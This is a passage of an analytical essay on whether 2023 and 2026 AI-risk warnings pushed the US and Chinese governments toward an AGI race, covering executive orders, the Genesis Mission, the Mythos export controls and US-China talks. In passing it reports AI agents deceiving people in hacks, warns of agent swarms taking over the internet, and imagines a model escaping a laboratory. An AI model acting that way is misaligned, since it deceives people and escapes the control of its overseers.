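The commission's evidence about China was thin. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but a journalist who went through the 793-page report found only a few mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending an American program. The journalist also found that the commissioners had called OpenAI a model and referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Helberg later became an under secretary of state. The commission can only advise, and Congress had created no such program by March 2026.

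Biden's last steps were more modest. In January 2025 he ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites for very large AI data centers, which developers would pay to build. In his farewell address he warned of AI's dangers and said that America, not China, had to lead.

### Trump removes the rules

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, ending the duty to report large training runs. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, to undo what the House Republican Policy Committee called burdensome requirements on AI developers. He also ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

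On 21 January Trump appeared at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, to announce Stargate. The companies said they would spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years, or about $125 billion a year, again about 0.4% of GDP. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) described Stargate as an example of excitement about AGI turning into industrial projects, which the companies justified by the need to keep up in a race. But the money was private, and Trump's part was mostly to endorse the project. He did not choose what the companies would build or promise to buy the result.

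While the companies were promising to build, the administration was cutting the government's own AI staff, when a crash program would have meant hiring more. In early 2025, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this meant losing most of the federal employees working on AI, including those working on its safety.

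### Paris

France hosted the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had expected the hosts to respect the work begun at Bletchley. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, he wrote that speakers in the opening session told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Bengio's safety report was given a back room, he wrote, and companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

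President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion plan for Europe. US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and told Europeans not to form partnerships with authoritarian governments that used AI for surveillance and propaganda.

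Britain and the United States both refused to sign the closing statement, for apparently opposite reasons. The British government complained that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American government did not give this reason, and observers guessed that officials disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. The Times reported that the Americans had insisted beforehand on leaving out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations. Britain's refusal did not mean it had stopped believing in the danger, since Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said at about this time that losing control of AGI "would be catastrophic".

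### New names for the institutes

Three days after the summit, Kyle's department renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech, and would still study loss of control. The government had already adopted a growth plan that included increasing its AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, for researchers and public bodies.

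The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institute, which the 2023 warnings had helped to create, also took on the task of assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. Its scientists still tested models for dangerous abilities, and nobody asked them to build models.

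### The AI Action Plan

*Winning the Race*, the US AI Action Plan published on 23 July 2025, opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Officials wrote that it was "imperative" for America and its allies to win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this line as an example of the case for racing. The plan's main measures were to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centers, discourage states from regulating AI and have the government, especially the Pentagon, buy more AI. Officials also promised to keep testing frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

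White House officials described a race for market share rather than for AGI. David Sacks, who led AI policy there, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". On this view, the government's job was to help American companies sell as widely as possible, including to China. The administration later allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and his colleagues counted this as evidence that Washington had not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

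### The Genesis Mission

U.S. officials were comparing AI to the Manhattan Project for months before they applied the comparison to a specific program. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). On 24 November that year, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described in the Federal Register as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He tied it to "a race for global technology dominance" in AI.

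The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a state AI project that any Western government has started. The Energy Department runs it through its 17 national laboratories, some of which date from the Manhattan Project, and plans to join their supercomputers, experimental equipment and scientific data into one AI platform. But the department says the goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. That does not require AGI, and nobody will be able to say exactly when it has happened.

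The money was also small. Trump set no budget in the order, and he signed it after large cuts to federal research grants, as Scientific American pointed out. The Energy Department announced $320 million of investments in December and then opened a $293 million competition for research teams, FedScoop reported. Congress had separately given the department and its nuclear weapons agency $265 million for AI, according to IFP, a science policy think tank. Even if none of these sums overlap, they total less than $900 million, or about 0.003% of GDP. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share more than a hundred times as large.

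Trump's budget request for 2027 included $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum computing office that would support the mission. Ambrose's institute reported that the department planned to take that money from hydrogen projects Congress had funded under Biden. The same budget would cut the department's Office of Science by 13% and the National Science Foundation by 55%. This combination worried the former officials and researchers who spoke to Tech Policy Press. In July 2026 the administration raised the mission's federal commitments to more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). If agencies spent all of it in one year, it would be about 0.016% of GDP.

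### Is China racing?

The case for an American crash program depends heavily on what China is doing. Since 2017, China's government has aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. It has also directed its economy toward chosen technologies far more than the US government has, so it could start a crash program more easily.

China's published plans describe wide adoption of AI rather than a crash program. The AI+ Initiative of 2025, the most detailed statement of its strategy, aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent goals are to strengthen the economy and cope with an aging population. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The planning ministry has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all technologies that benefit a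 country through wide use.

The Chinese government has not acted as if it were in a hurry to build AGI, either. The usual method, training ever larger models, would call for gathering the country's scarce advanced chips in one place, and Transformer found no concerted move to do this. Chinese developers mostly compete on efficiency and practical use. Zhipu, one of the developers that openly pursue AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

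Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that American actors had almost entirely constructed the story that China was racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues agreed that China "does not yet appear bent on racing", and noted that neither country had adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They feared that Beijing might start to race if Americans kept insisting that it already was. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards.

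There is some evidence on the other side. In 2018, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he told it that AI was a "strategic technology" and that China had to master advanced chips and basic software. Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist, wrote in the party's newspaper in 2025 that AI was a commanding height in the competition between major powers. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Rendall and his colleagues cited an NBC report from October 2025 that Chinese talk of superintelligence was growing.

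Two Chinese actions are stronger evidence of a crash program than speeches are. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan over five years to the AI industry, which is about 0.15% of Chinese GDP a year and a larger share than any American public program devoted to AI. The government also told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) refers to both. But the bank was offering finance to a whole industry, from chips to robots, and a state can protect its experts without planning to build AGI.

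Outsiders cannot see the Chinese leadership's private discussions, so a secret program remains possible. A large one would be hard to hide, because it would need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. It is also unclear how much of China's caution is a choice. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital than their American rivals, so they would gain little by copying them, and the government could change its mind if the shortage eased.

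The American and Chinese efforts compare with a crash program as follows.

| Effort | Public money | Central direction | Secrecy | Rival | AGI as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% of GDP at peak | Army | Yes | Germany | An atomic bomb |
| Apollo | 0.4% of GDP at peak | NASA | No | Soviet Union | A Moon landing |
| Safety institutes, 2023–24 | Under 0.01% of GDP | Yes, for testing | Only about company information | None | No |
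| Commission's proposal | No amount named | Contracts with companies | Not specified | China | Yes |
| Stargate | Privately financed | No | No | China | OpenAI's aim, not the state's |
| AI Action Plan | No AGI program | No | No | China | No |
| Genesis Mission | About 0.003% of GDP by early 2026 | Energy Department | No | Other countries in general | No |
| China's AI plans | Large state finance, total unknown | Partial | Some limits on travel | United States | Only to "explore" |

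Only the Commission's proposal made AGI a state goal, and nobody carried it out. The Action Plan consisted mostly of race rhetoric and deregulation. Stargate added private construction, and only the Genesis Mission had the state build much itself.

### Why American policy turned toward competition

Americans were talking about an AI race with China before the 2023 warnings. Defense contractors and think tanks began doing so in 2017, after Beijing published its AI plan for 2030. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cited. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that strict rules on technology such as facial recognition would make America fall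 behind China. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for much more military spending on AI.

Trump's victory is the simplest explanation for the deregulation that followed. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office, so news from China could not have prompted the repeal.

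Even so, officials soon offered such news as a justification. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and DeepSeek had spent far less on training. Sacks said it proved that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". Schriver called the timing helpful for tightening export controls. The release strengthened the arguments of people who had already made up their minds, but it cannot have caused the revocation or the Commission's proposal two months earlier.

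Companies supplied much of the language that officials used. Abiri, who teaches law in China, examined the largest AI companies' responses when the White House asked for advice on its Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could weaken national security. Its response mentioned China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal. Google described a global competition and wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test powerful models for security risks, but also asked it to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers" to rapid deployment.

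Abiri called the resulting doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules now to win the race and fix the problems afterwards. He argued that this works only if a lead won by speed lasts, safety rules slow developers by enough to matter, and the winner's gains outweigh the new dangers. He doubted all three. On a popular ranking where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although America had about ten times as much AI computing power. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development could reply that even a few months' lead might one day be decisive. Abiri would answer that this makes control of the technology more urgent, since both sides would be hurrying toward systems they could not manage.

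His evidence is stronger on what people said than on what effect it had. Congress had failed to pass a general AI law under Biden, when the White House favored safeguards, so the race argument may have given lawmakers a respectable reason to do what they would have done anyway. The argument also failed in some important cases. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to beat China, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In California, opponents of a bill requiring safety tests ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it in 2024, but a year later signed a narrower law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

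The best evidence that fear of AGI encouraged competition comes from the Biden years. After ChatGPT appeared, several of Biden's senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. People concerned about extreme risks had helped spread these ideas, and some held important posts. RAND's Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford before he helped develop the 2022 chip controls. In January 2025 two Axios reporters wrote that every private conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China". In 2024 Amodei proposed that democracies use their lead in chips to build powerful AI first and then bargain with authoritarian states from a position of strength.

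Transformer, which gets most of its money from the foundation that financed much of this network, traced the belief in a decisive advantage through these officials and advisers. But those officials relied on the chip controls and did not ask Congress to fund a state AGI project. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race much harder, and people in Washington policy circles reportedly read his essay. The Commission published its proposal five months later, but its members have not said they got the idea from him.

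The officials who moved furthest toward open competition believed the warnings least. Krishnan thought it was a mistake to expect AGI soon, and Vance did not want to discuss safety. Neither saw a need for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, because neither expected it soon. They deregulated because they thought AI was an ordinary, very valuable technology that American companies ought to sell to the world.

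## What happened when the warnings were repeated in 2026?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who had warned the Senate about AI in 2023, published an essay of nearly 20,000 words in which he said humanity "needs to wake up". He thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). Over the following months, he and others repeated the 2023 warnings with better evidence to a president who had revoked his predecessor's safety rules.

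Government responses were mixed. In June the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, a stronger step than any American official had taken against a developer in 2023 or 2024. In September Trump rejected a call from the leading AI companies for a general slowdown. He and Xi agreed to keep talking about AI's dangers, but their governments went on competing over chips. By early December, no government had announced a state program to build AGI.

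### Alarm over Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could, when asked, find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, which it also limited to a select group.

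In 2023 Amodei had asked senators to worry about what models might do in two or three years. Now officials were dealing with an actual model, Mythos, and agencies were scrambling to get access to it. But only two months earlier, the Pentagon had effectively barred Anthropic from federal contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. After Mythos, the White House began drafting guidance that would let agencies get around this designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. As Campos had feared in 2022, officials responded to AI's power as well as its danger, and wanted to use Mythos as well as control it.

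For a few weeks the administration considered going much further than Biden had. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might license AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Others wanted the government to see new models first, without power to block them. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department extended the voluntary testing arrangement that the AI Safety Institute had begun with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, signing new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's AI company, xAI.

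### The dispute over an executive order

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, in front of the heads of the leading companies. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the guests were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, who had already left his post as the White House's AI chief, telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". One source said the order was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

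The leaked draft order asked very little of companies. A developer could ask the government whether a new model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and could then share it with officials for up to 90 days before release so that they could find and repair the software flaws it exposed. The drafters specified that nothing in the section authorized compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two legal scholars, supported the draft but acknowledged drawbacks. Companies that took part would release their models later than those that did not, and the government's small testing body might struggle to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein also thought that without the order, officials would still intervene in AI, but through back channels and probably in a panic.

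Trump's own side was divided. Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risks seriously and wanted Trump to sign. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and more than 60 other figures from the president's movement had urged him to make testing compulsory, which went further than the draft.

Trump signed a softened version on 2 June. The main change was that companies would share a model for up to 30 days instead of 90. They could still decline. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the framework covered, and the Treasury would set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. CSIS doubted that developers would change their behavior, because most of the large ones had already agreed to government testing.

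A few days later Trump followed the order with a national security memorandum. It told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to test systems rigorously before relying on them, and it banned the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took the two documents as evidence that the administration had become more cautious. CSIS concluded that the worry over Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little. On the wording of the order alone, CSIS has the better case. Some of the memorandum was more about controlling suppliers than about safety, since it let officials cancel contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with administration policy, as Anthropic's had.

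### Two models forced off the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any power to license models, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both from public use. Officials feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). They used export law because Congress had passed no AI safety law. The ban lasted a couple of weeks.

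Biden's order had given officials no power to stop a release, but Trump's officials stopped one with a tool that Washington had previously used against China. This was restraint, though of a narrow kind. They limited who could use two finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. They also acted on the danger of criminals or foreign hackers misusing a model, which fits more easily into existing security policy than the danger of losing control of one.

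OpenAI was affected next. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said officials had asked for the limit. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the reviews were now voluntary in name only, noting that OpenAI had just seen the government pull a rival's products. He also complained that officials had reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. A president with this power could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, or give only one political party access to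 a new model before an election. But Conner allowed that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and he wanted Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

Nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows whether the company agreed out of fear. But Altman's complaint shows that OpenAI would have launched more widely without the request, so the government delayed a frontier model by about twelve days. Sacks had helped block a voluntary order in May because it might become a licensing system. By August, critics were describing such a system, and it had fewer rules than the order he had opposed.

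### Amodei's call to slow down

That summer, Amodei complained about the pace of government in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. On 12 September he asked for AI itself to slow down.

He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He also warned of dangers including loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He wrote that companies should stop competing for technical supremacy and jointly slow the growth of their models' abilities while they worked on safety. They should also bring in outside evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices, and Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*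 (2026). Because one company could not slow the field alone, he wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China.

In 2023 Amodei had emphasized keeping America's lead, but now he was also asking for talks with China. He also had more support, with Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all indicating some agreement. Altman told Fortune that he would put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and that his colleagues had discussed pausing tests. Recent hacks in which AI agents had deceived people made the warning easier to believe.

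### The replies

Trump answered the next day, at his golf resort in Ireland. He said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that would not happen. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the alarm was "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. On social media he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them, and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and clever president.

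Sacks suggested a motive for the proposal, which Trump had not done. He said it looked like regulatory capture, in which established companies welcome rules because newcomers cannot afford to follow them. He argued that Amodei and Altman were free to slow down if they found their unreleased models frightening, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that caution was in their interest because they would face huge lawsuits if their products caused a serious cyberattack.

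That last point is fair, and Anthropic did promise to act alone on outside evaluators. But Sacks did not answer Amodei's main argument, that a company slowing down alone merely loses its place to a less careful one. The officials who told companies to slow down voluntarily were also telling the public that America must not lose the race.

Congress did not act quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Garekar found that congressional leaders were willing to say something should be done but had no firm plan, even though voters were souring on AI and the midterm elections were less than seven weeks away. Members had proposed ideas including a ban on superintelligent AI and rules on biological and nuclear risks. Two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, were already before Congress when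 Conner wrote.

The reception abroad was no better. Chinese state media called the slowdown an American strategy to contain China, while Trump called it a conspiracy that benefited China, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. European governments said halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had asked only for a slower pace. Amodei had also proposed negotiating with Beijing, but the state media's response still fits Campos's worry that people in China would see safety as an American imposition.

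### Trump and Xi talk about AI

Trump and Xi had already agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that they signed nothing on guardrails and that licensed American chips had still not reached China by September. In July, Reuters learned that Bessent would lead an American team in talks planned for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Quartz (2026). Amodei's September essay therefore cannot have caused these talks. Mythos may have done more to bring them about. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* links to an earlier article in which the same writer asked whether the model was restarting the dialogue, and Bessent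 had a large part in Washington's handling of both the model and the dialogue.

The Geneva talks of 2024 gave reasons to expect little. The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had sent diplomats who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, blamed the lack of progress on this mismatch. Its researchers advised Washington to refuse, as it had in 2024, any deal that traded chips for promises about safety.

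The two delegations discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi arrived, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", that China wanted the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that, at the White House that day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control. Trump had therefore described China's position wrongly, or at least incompletely.

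At the summit, the governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading, because the talks cover ordinary AI as well as anything far beyond human ability. Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun calling the whole technology "super intelligence", or SI. The governments also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War telephone hotline. The White House reported that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

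In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had explained what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. China's government later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

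### Shenzhen

Bessent described the aims more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the dialogue to help prevent misunderstandings, but told his audience not to expect the rivalry to end.

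Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. The new rules also restricted Chinese companies that rented computing power in data centers outside China, which had let them use chips they could not buy. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, for the third time that year. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi again called for human control.

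Bessent announced the most specific result on American television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. This agreement is much broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which applied only to nuclear weapons. It is also less precise, because almost any weapon system has a human somewhere in the chain of decisions. Bessent presented it as separate from the competition, and argued in the same interview that a strong American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

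It is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place that month. The White House had promised the "next exchange" by November, which suggests that it counted the September consultations as the first. On 17 November the talks were still due, and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No report of a separate session had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

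### What was binding

Few of these measures were legally binding. The chip controls were, as were the export controls on Anthropic's two models while they lasted. The June order and memorandum bound federal agencies. Companies could legally refuse to share their models with the government for 30 days, although after June they had reason to think that refusing might harm them. The dialogue, the incident channel, the guardrails and the understanding on military decisions were announcements, and no one published a way to check whether either side kept its word.

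The incident channel could still matter more than its legal status suggests. It would not prevent a model from escaping a Chinese or American laboratory and attacking computers abroad, but a quick explanation might stop the other government from treating the attack as deliberate.

### 2023 and 2026 compared

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Hundreds of researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Amodei, with support from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft |
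| Main evidence | GPT-4 and forecasts of later models | Mythos's hacking ability and incidents involving AI agents |
| Main request | A six-month pause, then licenses and tests | A joint slowdown, outside evaluators and talks with China |
| Who listened in Washington | Biden's White House and senators of both parties | Bessent and some of Trump's allies, but not Trump in September |
| Action on American developers | Voluntary promises and a duty to report large training runs | Voluntary reviews, two models withdrawn and one delayed |
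| Europe | A British summit and testing institute, and agreement on the EU's AI Act | Governments rejected a halt |
| United States and China | Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Washington tightened chip controls | A dialogue and incident channel, and Washington tightened chip controls |
| State program to build AGI | None | None announced by early December |

The most telling difference from 2023 is the order of events. Governments acted after the public warnings in 2023, but in 2026 the American government took its strongest step three months before Amodei called for a slowdown, and it ridiculed the call. Officials who were hostile to regulation acted because of what a particular model could do, not because of a general argument from the people who built such models.

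That may be because Mythos gave them proof. It may also be because cyberattacks are a familiar threat, and officials already had legal powers and agencies to deal with them. The administration may also have acted out of spite. It had been fighting Anthropic in court since the Pentagon dispute, and Conner thought it didn't deserve the benefit of the doubt, given its history of punishing opponents. But spite is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 was also limited and OpenAI was not part of that fight.

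Trump also already believed in a race with China before the 2026 warnings, so Amodei's essay did not give him the idea. He had cited the American lead as a reason to postpone the May order, months before the essay, and he gave the same answer in September. He accepted that AI was immensely valuable but dismissed the claim that it might escape control. Under Grace's game, we would expect that combination to produce an arms race.

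Trump did not respond by having the state build AGI. Companies were still building the frontier models in November, when the White House's website listed "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities. Trump's officials spent the year deciding when companies could release those models, how quickly the armed forces should adopt them and which chips China could buy.

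## Does the lack of a crash program show restraint?

By December 2026, more than three and a half years after the pause letter, no government had openly started a crash program to build AGI. This is what we would expect if governments had understood the warnings and chosen to hold back, but also if they had barely listened. The lack of a program is evidence against the fear that the warnings would start a race only if a government inclined to race would probably have started one by then.

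Four reasons could plausibly explain why no government started a crash program to build AGI. Officials may have accepted the danger and wanted no part in building AGI, or they may have doubted that it was near. They may have left the work to private companies, or governments may have been slow. All four can be partly true, but each implies more than the lack of a program, and what officials said and did in 2023 and 2024 helps to tell them apart.

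### Fear of the danger

If Biden's senior officials had refused to build AGI because it might escape control, they would have had the same reason to stop companies from building it. They would probably have tried to limit the largest training runs, or at least have said that the danger was why the state would not build AGI itself. But they limited no training runs, and when Sullivan explained why the government was not paying to train frontier models, he talked about the strength of American companies. They also pressed the armed forces to adopt AI faster, but that fits any of the four explanations, since few people thought the systems of 2024 were AGI.

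Biden seems to have been alarmed mainly by AI harms smaller than extinction. His Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings and his science advisers at two more, and a meeting to settle the executive order, scheduled for half an hour, lasted 70 minutes, according to Fortune (2023). His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, called him "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", and gave as examples fake images of Biden and his dog, bad poetry and cloned voices. Biden also told Air Force cadets in June that he had heard scientists say AI might overtake human thinking. But alarm mainly about forgeries gives a president no particular reason to build AGI or to renounce it.

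Sunak came closer to accepting the larger danger. In October 2023 he quoted the extinction statement and announced that Britain was taking the unusual step of publishing its own analysis of AI's risks, including an assessment by its intelligence agencies. But he put loss of control among the least likely outcomes, and he expected AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution, electricity or the internet had, which gave him reason to want Britain to have plenty of it.

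Britain is still the best evidence that fear of the danger held a government back. Ministers had set aside £100 million to build national AI capabilities, and after hearing the warnings they spent it on testing other people's models. They gave up little, because that sum would have bought only a small part of a frontier program.

### Doubt that AGI was near

Officials who doubted that AGI was coming would have argued about how to define it, concentrated on systems already on sale and left the rest for later. Much of Washington did this in 2023 and 2024. The senators behind the roadmap asked their committees to define AGI, and Sullivan told an audience of officers that the uncertainty about AI's future was unprecedented.

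Governments were already indifferent to AGI companies when the 2023 warnings came. Before ChatGPT, a contributor to an online forum wondered why officials treated companies that openly said they were building AGI like any other exciting technology firm, and assumed that officials took the claim for marketing. A reader pointed out that governments had been almost as relaxed about companies that promised to colonize Mars or make fusion power cheap.

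But some senior officials expected AGI. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said after leaving office that the administration had been laying foundations for something that would arrive under its successors. This frustrated Ezra Klein of the New York Times, who interviewed him for *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025). Klein said people in Washington talked of perhaps the most transformative technology in history arriving within two or three years, and yet "Everything is voluntary". Buchanan replied that someone could see the technology coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. He thought chip controls were worth imposing early regardless, and that the AI Safety Institute would help the next administration manage whatever came.

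Buchanan believed the forecast and still did not call for a state project. In late 2025 he told the podcast host Jordan Schneider, in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence or to give up the lead in AI. However, one adviser cannot start a crash program, and the measure he was proudest of, the chip controls, slowed a rival. He also said the controls made sense without AGI, since the same chips were useful for work on nuclear weapons and codes.

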